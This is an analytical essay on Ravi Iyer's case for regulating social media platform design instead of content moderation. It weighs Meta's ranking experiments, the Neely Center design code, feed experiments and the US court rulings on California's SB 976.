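# Ravi Iyer's argument for regulating platform design rather than content

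## Why Iyer thinks content moderation cannot fix social media

Ravi Iyer is a social psychologist who argues that governments should regulate how companies build social media platforms, not which posts they allow. He is managing director of the Neely Center, which studies ethics and technology at the University of Southern California. Before that he worked for more than four years at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. His argument rests on three claims: removing bad posts one at a time cannot repair social media, changes to the product can do much of the repair, and a government can require those changes without regulating speech. The first claim grew out of what he saw at Meta.

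Iyer's academic subject was polarization. He has worked with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt since 2007. In an introduction to Iyer's *Why Haidt and Schmidt's Proposed Social Media Reforms Are Insufficient*, Haidt credits him with building YourMorals.org, the website behind much of Haidt's research on moral psychology. Iyer told Hendrix (2023), in *A Design Code for Big Tech*, that he joined Facebook because he could work on polarization there and reach many people. He started as a data science manager in News Feed Integrity, one of the teams that dealt with harmful content. About six months later, the company cut back its polarization work. Iyer, who had moved his family for the job, looked for areas where managers were still willing to act, and found them in elections and in countries at risk of violence. He then became a research manager, which let him ask users whether their idea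 of hate speech matched Facebook's, and often it did not. He last moved to the core News Feed team because he had come to think that the integrity teams were cleaning up problems caused by decisions that only the product teams could change.

Content moderation means deciding which individual posts or accounts to remove, label or demote under rules about what people may say. Platform design covers the product choices that apply regardless of a post's content, such as ranking goals, default settings, sharing limits, notifications and endless scrolling. Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent.

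Engagement matters here because large platforms order their feeds largely by predicting it. In the simplest version, software estimates the probability that a user will take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = P(like) × weight(like) + P(comment) × weight(comment) + P(share) × weight(share) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a comment or share has a weight of 10. A friend's holiday photograph has a 20% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, so it scores 0.50. An alarming rumor has a 5% chance of a like, 6% of a comment and 4% of a share, so it scores 1.05. The rumor ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like the photograph. A comment from someone who thinks the rumor is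 disgraceful also counts as much as one from someone who believes it.

### The case against relying on moderation

Iyer published "Content Moderation is a Dead End" on October 7, 2022, in the newsletter of the Psychology of Technology Institute. The technology analyst Benedict Evans had already raised the question in "Is content moderation a dead end?", where he compared the problem to the malware of the late 1990s, which Microsoft fought partly by closing off openings in its own software. Mike Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, had gone further in "Masnick's Impossibility Theorem". He argued that moderation at scale will always frustrate very large groups of people, though he did not conclude that companies should give up on it. Iyer agrees with most of this but puts more weight on what moderation does not address.

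In January 2025, Meta replaced its third-party fact-checking program with notes written by users, reduced moderation more broadly, and changed how its algorithms treat politics, gender and other social topics. Iyer (2025) restated his argument in response. In *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, he wrote that fact-checking, which many commentators saw as the main loss, had never been large enough to matter. He cited a count of 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020, on platforms with hundreds of millions of American users.

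The count, from Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program*, covers a single month, five years before the decision Iyer used it to judge, when the program was still growing. In The Hill's *Critics fear Facebook fact-checkers losing misinformation fight*, Lead Stories, the small publication that did half of those checks, said it meant to go from 60 or 70 checks a month to 200. Meta also applied fact-checkers' ratings to matching posts, as PolitiFact explained, so one check could affect many copies of a claim. Still, the order of magnitude looks right. Full Fact's *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* (2025), a British partner's defense of the program, gives a total of 2,596 cases in six years, or about 36 a month.

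Fact-checking is only a small part of moderation, however, and other parts operate on a much larger scale. Pluralistic (2022), in which Cory Doctorow summarizes the work of the legal scholar evelyn douek, reports that Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021. Software made most of those decisions, mostly based on how accounts behaved, with little regard to what they said. The figure therefore does little to refute the complaint that moderation reaches too little. It shows that platforms can act on a vast scale when they don't have to judge speech, which is close to Iyer's own view. But a rule that catches accounts by their behavior is partly moderation and partly design, which blurs the line he draws between the two. In a TIME article about the war between Israel and Hamas, Iyer wrote that moderation will never affect more than a small fraction of harmful content. This claim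 is best read as applying to speech that requires judgment. He did not say how small the fraction is, and any estimate would depend on what counts as harmful.

False news spreads fast, and Iyer also doubts that many of the 302 checks arrived in time to prevent harm. In his wartime example, church officials could deny a false report of damage to St. Porphyrius Church in Gaza because it named a place and an event, though an air strike did hit the church several days later. Most inflammatory posts are vaguer than that report. Nobody can disprove a claim that the other side is committing sexual assault everywhere, for instance, and a moderator who removes it may also be removing a warning or evidence of a real crime. Supporters of each side have strong reasons to repeat such claims, and people with no stake in the war compete to post them first to gain followers and advertising money.

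Moderators also make mistakes. Platforms leave most of the judging to outsourced workers who have less time and expertise than fact-checkers. Iyer quotes the journalist Casey Newton, who wrote that most people he knows have landed in "Facebook jail" once or twice, usually over something innocuous. Iyer argues that this has led to a backlash in the United States, where majorities on both the left and the right think platforms suppress political opinions, and few people trust the companies to judge what is true. Influencers who court young men tell them that the censorship is part of a wider oppression.

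Such polls measure what people believe about censorship, and people can hold those beliefs even when moderators make the right decisions. Iyer makes this point in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay he wrote with the researcher Jonathan Stray and the peacebuilder Helena Puig Larrauri. When a platform penalizes one group more than another, people see it as bias, even if the groups break the rules at different rates. Error rates also differ between languages, so in a conflict between two language communities, moderation will tend to favor one side. The distrust is therefore good evidence that people will always fight over moderation, but weaker evidence that moderators are usually wrong.

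Even perfect enforcement would miss much dangerous speech, because it breaks no rule. Iyer's main example is "fear speech", which warns of a threat from some group without attacking the group directly. *Ethically Designing Social Media*, the David Eccles School of Business' summary of one of his talks, describes how rumors about child abductions in India led mobs to lynch people. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite research that often finds fear speech more common than hate speech. They see no way to write a rule against it, because ordinary crime reporting also spreads fear, and people need that reporting to keep themselves safe. According to an internal Facebook document that Iyer quotes in TIME, the company often could not act on personal stories, leading questions or derision, and troublemakers exploited those gaps as they learned the rules.

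Iyer's final reason for thinking moderation cannot fix social media is that it leaves in place the incentive to produce this material. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, then the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that his company's most divisive work was spreading furthest, which gave it a reason to make more. He blamed a change that had raised the weights on comments and reshares in the ranking rule above. Removing a post does not change those weights. Iyer compares moderation to scooping a glass of water from a dirty stream, cleaning it, and pouring it back, an analogy he credits to the journalist Maria Ressa. He told Hendrix that cleaning the glass is worthwhile if you were about to drink it, but something upstream is still polluting the water, and there will be more glasses to clean tomorrow.

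Iyer calls moderation a "dead end" because he thinks it cannot fix social media, but he still considers it useful. In 2025 he wrote that it is "essential for a limited set of harms", and he praises the people who do it. He wants moderators to act in clear cases, such as a photograph passed off as something it is not, preferably after the platform has reduced the reward for grabbing attention. This is also why Meta's ranking change worried him more than the loss of the fact-checkers. He feared that Meta would respond to an American argument about free speech by undoing protections it had built into its feeds for dangerous places such as Ethiopia.

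### Whether better moderation would answer him

Much of this describes moderation by tired people and crude software. Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's earliest content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks language models can change that. In a talk at Harvard in March 2024 (Prithvi Iyer, *Transcript*, 2024), Willner argued that the real failure is in sorting posts under any set of rules, though the public argues about what the rules should be. He once asked 12 Facebook employees, each with a year's experience, to decide separately which images of child sexual abuse the company should report. They agreed about 40% of the time, even though most people would expect this category to be the easiest.

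Willner's explanation is mostly about human limits. A moderator making a thousand decisions a day cannot work from a hundred-page policy, so companies write five or six pages instead. Older software only imitates moderators' past decisions, and needs tens of thousands of new examples whenever the policy changes. A language model can read the policy with each post, apply new wording immediately, and give a reason that someone can check. Willner still expects errors and biases, and suspects that the fuzziness of language sets a fairly low limit on how good any system can get.

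Models have become far more capable since he spoke, which strengthens his case on cost and consistency but weakens parts of Iyer's. A model can assess a post before anyone sees it, and it can take in a policy long enough to deal with local context, which Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri considered impossible at scale in 2023. But no model could have known from the text alone whether a church in Gaza was still standing. Lower moderation costs also don't stop people from disagreeing about how to classify posts. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 moderation professionals. One said that in one of the biggest datasets, about a third of the raters disagreed even on material labeled toxic. Another said that a model stops improving at some level because there is no objective truth beyond that level to learn.

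Fear speech is the harder test. Even if a model could identify every frightening post about a minority, the platform would still have to decide which ones to remove, and some would be true and useful. Publishers would still gain more reach by getting as close as they could to the threshold for removal. Iyer expected generative AI to make moderation harder because it also lets people produce more of these posts. On balance, Willner's case greatly weakens the complaints about speed and inconsistency, but it doesn't answer the one about incentives.

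Moderation professionals argue instead that companies have never funded moderation properly. The participants in Blackwell's workshops overwhelmingly agreed that companies could and should invest more. They described low pay, high quotas and a culture that rewards new features over upkeep. Fast (2025), in *Neely Ethics and Tech Update Issue 7*, reports Iyer's remark that enforcement against groups that target children on Facebook will fail however much Meta spends, unless it changes the underlying design. His remark is a prediction, and the professionals' complaint is that no company has tried well-funded moderation.

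Some participants doubted that money would be enough, though. One noted that Facebook had spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people without obvious improvement. Another said that no budget would settle conflicts over values. When Blackwell asked what stood in the way, participants repeatedly pointed to growth. One with experience of Facebook said that anything introduced there to reduce harm also reduced engagement. Iyer agrees with this diagnosis, but it also applies to design changes. A company that underfunds moderation because it reduces engagement has the same motive to resist a better feed, and Iyer watched Facebook drop its polarization work within months of his arrival. This is a large part of why he wants minimum standards from outside, such as the Neely Center's design code.

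### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

In a recent field experiment that bears on the premise, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit through a six-week trial. Their University of Warwick working paper, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, covers two waves of the trial, one during the 2024 US election campaign and one outside it. All the participants installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, it hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted more than a third of human raters would call toxic (a score above 0.33). For the rest, it hid either nothing or a matching share of posts picked at random.

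The filter made people feel worse. Symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not explain the result. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was larger for people whose feeds held more posts from peers, and almost absent among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues infer that hostile posts also provide company by showing people what those around them are arguing about.

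This result partly supports Iyer's argument. Removing bad posts one by one, while leaving the rest of the platform unchanged, did not produce the benefit most people would expect. But the extension changed only what one person saw, and that person's friends went on reading, answering and sharing the same posts. When a platform removes a post, it removes it for everyone and may change what people write next. The trial also provides little evidence about harassment or violence, the harms Iyer focused on at Meta. The researchers explicitly reject the conclusion that moderation is futile, citing evidence that reducing the supply of hateful content can curb hate crimes offline. They suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or treating posts from peers more leniently than those from influencers and institutions.

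The result also raises a concern about Iyer's preferred remedy. A feed that stops rewarding angry posts will show people fewer of them. If no longer seeing their friends' quarrels made the participants lonely, a change in ranking could make users lonely too. Experiments on ranking could test this by measuring loneliness and mood as well as the amount of toxic content.

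## The design changes Iyer proposes and the evidence for them

Iyer mainly wants to change ranking, but he also proposes other changes. In 2023 the Neely Center published a design code for social media, which by its own count contains nine minimum standards. Early signers included Haidt, former employees of Twitter, Facebook and Google, and Frances Haugen, who leaked a large set of internal Facebook documents in 2021. In its launch announcement, the Neely Center called the code a minimum that a broad group could agree on and took no position on whether companies should adopt it voluntarily or governments should require it.

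Iyer told Hendrix in 2023 that the code reflects what worked best at Meta during crises and elections. Platforms use the term "break-the-glass measures" for these temporary design changes, which lower risk during an emergency. Outsiders who heard about them often asked why a company would ever turn them off. The code covers ranking goals, user controls, limits on very active accounts, privacy defaults, endless scroll and autoplay, device settings for children, and the publication of product experiments. A 2024 Minnesota bill, HF 4400, adopted several of these ideas in more precise form. The slides in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Preventing Unwanted Experiences* set out the bill's rules.

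### Ranking goals and user controls

The code would have platforms rank posts by quality instead of predicted engagement, especially in important conversations, so that angry and misleading posts lose their advantage. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Webinar Deck* (2025) calls the trouble with engagement "the potato chip problem". Guests may keep eating chips even though they wish the host hadn't put them out, and a host who looks only at how much they eat will refill the bowl.

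The alternative is a quality signal, meaning evidence of what users value on reflection. Iyer's coauthor Stray explains how platforms produce one in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024). They ask some users about particular posts, for instance whether a video was informative or misleading, then train a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. Platforms use the same technology to predict clicks.

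Here is an invented example. A platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Engagement score | Predicted quality | Score from likes and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2.01 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

Post B scores much higher than post A when the platform ranks by engagement. If the platform drops the comment and share weights and adds the quality signal with a weight of 1, post A leads by 0.70 to 0.36, without anyone at the company having judged either post.

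In this example, A overtakes B mainly because the platform drops the old weights. Ranking by likes alone would put A ahead, 0.10 to 0.06. If the platform kept the old weights and added the quality signal, B would still win, 2.31 to 1.15, and the signal would need a weight of almost 5 to reverse the order. This matters because companies can truthfully say they already use quality signals. Stray thinks no large platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2015. Iyer objects that engagement still dominates the formula.

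The code would also let users state what they do and don't want to see, and would require platforms to honor those choices even when users' clicks contradict them. This should reduce the number of posts that people look at and regret. But Stray told Hendrix that most controls are used by only 1% or 2% of users. A small X on each post does better because it is always visible, and its use correlates strongly with what people say about the post in surveys. Since most people keep the default settings, the ranking goal probably matters more than the controls.

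### Limits on reach, contact and time

A few very active people can dominate a platform. Iyer cites a leaked document in which a small set of Facebook users accounted for nearly half of all uncivil comments. Arguing with them only made them more visible. HF 4400 would stop new accounts from commenting, messaging, inviting or sending friend requests more than the median user does. Established accounts could do more, but their effect on others would shrink once their activity passed two standard deviations from the median. These limits are meant to reduce harassment and manipulation by small groups, and they would not restrict how much anyone can read.

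These numbers need adjusting. If more than half of users write no comments on a given day, the median is zero, and the rule, read literally, would keep new users from commenting at all. A few hyperactive accounts also inflate the standard deviation, which raises the threshold meant to catch them. Iyer has also suggested making accounts earn trust, judged partly by downvotes, before they can reach a wide audience. One reader of his essay objected that hostile groups could use downvotes to bully someone.

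Many platforms make accounts public by default and let strangers contact their users. HF 4400 would make accounts private by default. Only friends of friends could open a conversation, only friends could see a user's location, and nobody could forward that user's posts. Users could change these settings, but platforms could not pressure them to. The defaults are expected to reduce fraud, harassment and sexual contact with children, which often begin with a message from a stranger. The bill's presenter conceded that they would weaken network effects, the value a platform gains as more people connect on it, but replied that users care about their experience, not the network. As evidence, the presenter cited a Common Sense Media finding that 33% of teenage girls thought public accounts affected them negatively and 22% thought they affected them positively, while nearly half gave neither answer.

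The code also tries to reduce the time children spend on apps. Infinite scroll and autoplay keep people on an app, and Iyer's plainest example of the harm is lost sleep. HF 4400 would ban both features on phones with parental controls, along with optimizing for time spent, non-urgent notifications, and visible engagement counts. The phone would signal to apps only that the user is a child. Iyer prefers this to estimating ages, which will always misclassify some adults and some children, and to checking identity documents, which he thinks nobody wants. However, this approach protects only children whose parents set it up, and he calls it "low hanging fruit", not a complete answer.

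The last part of the code concerns product experiments, randomized tests in which a company gives some users a changed version of a product and compares their outcomes with everyone else's. Platforms run these tests constantly and keep most of the results private. Publishing the results would show outsiders which designs cause harm, and so what the next version of the code should contain, though it would not reduce harm directly.

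### Flammable materials

Iyer's favorite analogy is the building code, which he borrowed from colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology. Society holds builders responsible for using flammable materials, but not for every fire. He thinks platforms should likewise be responsible for designs that encourage harmful posts, but not for every harmful post.

The analogy also explains why he wants common standards. A builder who uses cheap, flammable cladding can undercut one who doesn't, and Iyer compares optimizing children's feeds for engagement to using that cladding. He told Hendrix that many executives would drop the practice if they could be sure their competitors would too. A minimum standard keeps companies from competing by lowering safety and leaves them free to compete on everything else.

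This is in some tension with another of his arguments. Stray and Iyer contend that giving quality more weight improves long-term retention, so companies should have a business reason to do it without a rule. Iyer answers that quality protections at Facebook hurt business metrics at first and took two years to show a benefit, and that it is hard to persuade a manager to wait that long. That is a reasonable case for a standard on ranking. The race to the bottom better explains why a rule is needed for children's screen time, since an app loses a child's attention for the night when the child puts the phone down and goes to sleep.

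Building codes also depend on knowing what burns. Iyer thinks this knowledge exists, and compares it to physics, which is the same everywhere.

### What the companies found

Facebook's own tests give his claim its most direct support. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri report that when Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its ranking formula for political content, visits fell by 0.18% and angry reactions fell by more than 50%. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also fell. When Facebook moved away from engagement-based ranking for health content, misinformation dropped by 12% and negative interactions by 7%.

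These are large effects for a very small loss of traffic. But the figures reached the public through journalists and leaks, and they come from a few of the many experiments Facebook has run. The political change was also part of an effort to show people less politics, so anger may have fallen partly because people saw fewer political posts rather than better ones. Iyer accepts that removing political content is not enough, and told Hendrix he hopes quality signals will reward better political content.

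The evidence on break-the-glass measures is harder to interpret. In Ethiopia, Facebook limited reshare chains, which can carry a post far from the people who know its author. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite a leaked document that connects a lower weight on predicted reshares with less inflammatory content in at-risk countries. They also credit WhatsApp's limits on forwarding with dramatic reductions in the spread of inflammatory rumors. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages and cannot read them, this is a clear example of a design change that works without anyone judging speech. Still, platforms tend to introduce several emergency measures at once, in places where events are moving fast, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate one cause from another.

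All of these tests measure posts and reactions rather than conflict. The three writers acknowledge this, so they also cite laboratory studies on fear and group hostility and reports from peacebuilders in Kenya, Lebanon and Sudan. This evidence makes a link from divisive posts to violence plausible, but it doesn't show how much violence a change in ranking would prevent.

In 2024 Stray, Iyer and several coauthors tried to find out how far other companies had reached the same conclusions. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* came out of an eight-hour, off-the-record workshop with current or former staff of eight platforms. It sets out about 20 propositions, each with the public evidence for it. Workshop participants disclosed that two more platforms had also reduced engagement terms for political content, but the meeting's rules kept those platforms unnamed.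 The paper also cites a 2019 Facebook test in which some users got a feed without any of the company's quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait. Those users ended up using Facebook less.

This test is good evidence that quality terms can benefit a platform. But the company itself defined clickbait and authoritativeness. In similar examples from the paper, Google's paid raters follow a manual of about 200 pages, and Facebook has used scores from professional raters. The Neely code instead lets users define quality, so that nobody has to rule on what is good. The success of company-defined quality doesn't guarantee that user-defined quality will work as well.

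*Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, turns the research into guidelines for platforms and lawmakers. Its standard is "long-term user value", which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) explains as outcomes that match people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Platforms would disclose the data and weights behind their feeds, offer at least one feed built for long-term value, and make such a feed the default for minors. Each year they would also exempt a group of users from all design changes for at least 12 months, then publish an audited comparison with everyone else. This comparison would reveal changes that raise clicks in the first month but increase regret by the tenth.

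Iyer and Stray also co-wrote *Better Feeds*, and their two earlier papers rely on many of the same Facebook leaks. The three works show that informed people agree, but they are not independent confirmations.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The most serious evidence against Iyer's claims about polarization comes from experiments that independent academics ran on Meta's feeds during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, *Reshares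 on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. The participants saw less news from untrustworthy sources and knew less about the news, but their polarization did not measurably change either.

A defender of the code could reply that it does not call for chronological feeds, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns can expose people to more abuse and reward accounts that post constantly. Facebook was also using emergency "break-the-glass" measures during part of the study. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that these measures had reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which served as the comparison. This makes the 2023 results harder to interpret and supports Iyer's view that such measures work.

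His deeper reply is about incentives. Discussing earlier studies that paid people to leave social media, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argued that a person who leaves still lives among publishers, politicians and friends who respond to what the platform rewards. The same is true of someone with an altered feed. Changing the order of posts for a few thousand people gave BuzzFeed no reason to write differently. I see no way for a trial that randomizes individual users to avoid this limit, which applies equally to the product experiments that Iyer wants platforms to publish. A fair test would change the ranking for a whole country or language community and track what publishers do next.

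Newer experiments have more mixed results. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025), Milli and colleagues come closest to testing the code's ranking goal. They asked Twitter users to rate posts from their own feeds and found that the engagement algorithm amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking the same posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

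In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed warmed people's feelings toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount. So ranking can affect polarization, even within days. But the extension used a language model to judge what each post said, which is the kind of judgment Iyer wants platforms to avoid.

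*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) found that turning off an algorithmic feed may not undo its effects. Over seven weeks in 2023, users who switched from a chronological feed to X's algorithm moved toward more conservative positions on several issues. Users who switched the other way did not move back, apparently because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither switch measurably changed how people felt about the opposing party.

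Together, the experiments support the claim that ranking changes what people see, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a content-neutral change would make people less hostile to one another.

### Comparing harm across platforms

Harm to teenagers calls for different evidence, which Iyer has helped to collect. The Neely Center repeatedly surveys people about their good and bad experiences on each platform. In USC Marshall's *Neely Center Efforts Turn Design Codes into Policy*, the center's director, Nathanael Fast, said the surveys had begun to show improvements after companies changed their designs, but he gave no figures.

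In a September 2026 paper in *JAMA Pediatrics*, Iyer, Fast and colleagues at Stanford and New York University report a survey of 472 Americans aged 13 to 17 that covered 20 platforms, including email and text messaging. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) reports that unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more violent images, unwanted sexual images and content that made teenagers feel worse about themselves, while TikTok disrupted sleep the most. *Negative feelings about life are more common among teens on Instagram* (Dolan, 2026) adds that YouTube users reported much less sleep disruption and negative comparison than users of TikTok or Instagram. More teenagers reported bullying in person than on any single platform.

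The pattern fits Iyer's account. Snapchat is built around messaging and TikTok around an endless feed, and each did worst on the harm one would expect from its design. But teenagers choose their platforms, so the differences may partly reflect who uses each one. Those who already sleep badly may open TikTok at midnight, and those who talk to strangers may prefer Snapchat. Platforms also differ in their users' ages, in how long people stay, in what their friends post and in dozens of design features. With 472 respondents spread over 20 platforms, the samples for the less popular ones must be small. Iyer suggests that regulators use such data to hold the worst platforms accountable. They can use the survey to decide which platforms to investigate, but showing that a particular feature causes harm would take an experiment, or at least repeated surveys before and after a company changes that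 feature.

Haidt, Hancock and Lim (2026), in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?*, describe plans for a regular national survey of teenagers, with the Neely Center as a partner. They model it on car safety, where researchers who collected crash data found that rigid steering columns were injuring drivers' chests. Haidt and Jeff Hancock, a Stanford researcher, both want the data, although Haidt thinks social media is a leading cause of the teenage mental health crisis and Hancock thinks it is one factor among many and has real benefits.

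Iyer does not think their disagreement has to be settled first. He told Hendrix about a figure from the leaked Facebook documents, that Instagram harmed about 30% of teenagers with body image issues, and said others had pointed out that it helped 35%. The average effect might be zero or slightly positive, but a benefit to one teenager does not help another who is worse off. People also don't need to explain the whole mental health crisis to object to a design that makes children lose sleep or exposes them to more bullying.

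This is a convincing reply to people who would do nothing because the average is near zero, but it is less helpful for choosing what to do. The same feature may harm some teenagers and help others, so removing it could take a benefit away from the 35%. Platforms could find out by reporting the results of their experiments separately for users who were struggling at the start.

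## Whether rules on design avoid rules on speech

Even a design change that works is of little use to an American legislator if the courts block the law requiring it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress and the states from abridging freedom of speech, and platforms have used it against one state law after another. Iyer's answer is that rules on design are not rules on speech. In his January 2025 article on Meta, Iyer makes the case in a few sentences, which amount to this argument:

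1. Companies rank posts by engagement to increase use of the product, and they convey no message by doing so.
2. A feature that conveys no message is a product function, not speech.
3. Governments may regulate product functions, as they regulate the safety of food and cars.
4. So governments may regulate engagement-based ranking without regulating speech.

Few people dispute the third step. Meta rejects the first, and some free-speech scholars reject the second.

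### Why he wants specific rules

In 2023 Iyer discussed the Kids Online Safety Act with Hendrix. The bill, then in Congress, would have given platforms a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable measures, in the best interests of minors, against harms such as bullying and addiction-like behavior. Iyer said he supported the idea but wanted such bills to name the features they cover. Otherwise an official could declare that posts by LGBTQ people harm children and use the duty to push those posts off platforms. Hendrix pointed out that the bill exempted anything a minor deliberately searched for, which suggested its drafters expected platforms to remove other material from feeds. Iyer agreed that the text was unclear on this.

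Iyer has the same worry about copying Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of rules for online services that children use. He credits the code with making infinite scroll and autoplay less prominent. But he thinks an American attorney general could abuse a vague law, because attorneys general disagree sharply about what children should see. He considers this less likely in Britain, though he admitted that he didn't know enough about British politics to be sure.

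An official would struggle to use a ban on autoplay against a political opponent, but a precise rule can still be unconstitutional. California specifically required platforms to hide like counts from children, and a court blocked that requirement as likely unconstitutional.

Iyer has also suggested that governments could recommend good design rather than require it, as they do with nutrition. When he suggested this, few free-speech groups had signed the Neely code, though several had given advice, and he thought they could accept a recommendation. A recommendation would avoid most of the legal trouble, but it would not stop the race to the bottom that makes him want a common minimum standard.

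### What the First Amendment protects

A court first asks whether a law restricts expression at all. If it does, the court asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its topic or message. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which few laws pass, because the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest and not be much broader than necessary.

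A design rule can therefore survive either because it does not restrict expression, as Iyer claims, or because it restricts expression neutrally and for a good enough reason.

The First Amendment also protects editorial discretion, the choice of which speech to carry and how to arrange it. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) summarizes the main cases. A state cannot make a newspaper print a politician's reply to criticism, or make a parade admit marchers whose message the organizers reject. But it can make a shopping center admit students with a petition, because that does not interfere with the owner's expression.

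In *Moody*, the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, had challenged both laws "on their face", asking courts to strike them down for everyone, not only for those suing. The Court sent the cases back in July 2024 because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. The majority added that Facebook and YouTube make protected choices when they use their own content standards to select and order posts in their main feeds. It also said that Texas could not interfere with those choices to get a better balance of views.

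However, the majority did not assess feed algorithms that respond only to users' behavior, without reference to a site's own standards, as the digital-rights group EFF noted. Iyer's first premise depends on that question remaining open. But the big platforms remove or demote some posts under their standards before they rank the rest by predicted behavior, so a court has to decide whether it can judge the two steps separately.

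### California's law on feeds for minors

California passed the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) in 2024. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not give a child a feed that selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about that child. Children can still search, follow accounts and ask to see more or less of something. Other provisions limited notifications, hid like counts, made children's accounts private by default and required annual reports on how many minors use each service.

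Iyer wrote that a court had upheld most of California's law on addictive feeds and recognized that optimizing for engagement is not free expression. He was describing the *Order Granting in Part & Den. in Part Mot. for Preliminary Injunction*, which Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on December 31, 2024. Davila did doubt that feeds driven only by past activity express anything. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, quotes his remark that they have "no apparent message being conveyed" in *Judge Allows California Regulation of Addictive Feeds to Go into Effect*.

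But Davila ruled only that NetChoice had not shown that most or all of the feeds covered by the rules were expressive, which it had to do because it had challenged the feed rules on their face. His ruling left open whether feeds are speech. The law also restricts the use of personal data whatever the ranking goal, so it does not specifically target optimizing for engagement. Davila had blocked the notification and reporting rules, and NetChoice (2025) announced that he had blocked "most" of the law. Before Iyer's article appeared, the same court had put all of SB 976 on hold until February 1 so that NetChoice could appeal.

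On appeal, Nelson (2025) placed feeds on a spectrum in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, writing for three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive, while one that only gives users what they appear to want "probably is not". A court has to know how a particular feed works to place it on that spectrum. NetChoice had given details for only three platforms, so the court let the feed rules stand for lack of evidence.

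The panel ruled differently on the two default settings. Making children's accounts private is content-neutral because it applies to any message, and it passed intermediate scrutiny. Hiding like counts is content-based because it stops a platform from telling a child a particular fact about a post. That rule probably fails strict scrutiny, because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead.

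Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, with details about their own feeds. Meta (2025) argued that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Davila (2026) rejected that argument in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in August 2026, and came much closer to Iyer's position. Each company had described its message as, roughly, "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the ranking software, rather than anyone at the company, selects what "this" is by predicting what each user will engage with. He called the result "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He wrote that nobody in a boardroom shows people cat videos because they think cats are good, whereas a rule against hate speech does express a moral judgment. He also found that courts can separate moderation, which SB 976 leaves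 alone, from the personalization that follows it.

This ruling supports Iyer's first premise, but the mirror metaphor is awkward for him. He thinks engagement-based ranking misreads what people want, and his evidence shows that the same user gets a different feed when people at the company change the ranking weights. Facebook presented its 2018 ranking change as a way to encourage meaningful interaction, which sounds like a view about what conversation should be. Davila replies that choosing a goal for an algorithm doesn't turn its output into a message. That is persuasive when the goal is to keep people on the app, but less so when the goal is to promote a kind of conversation. Under Nelson's spectrum, a company could strengthen its legal position by building more of its own values into its ranking.

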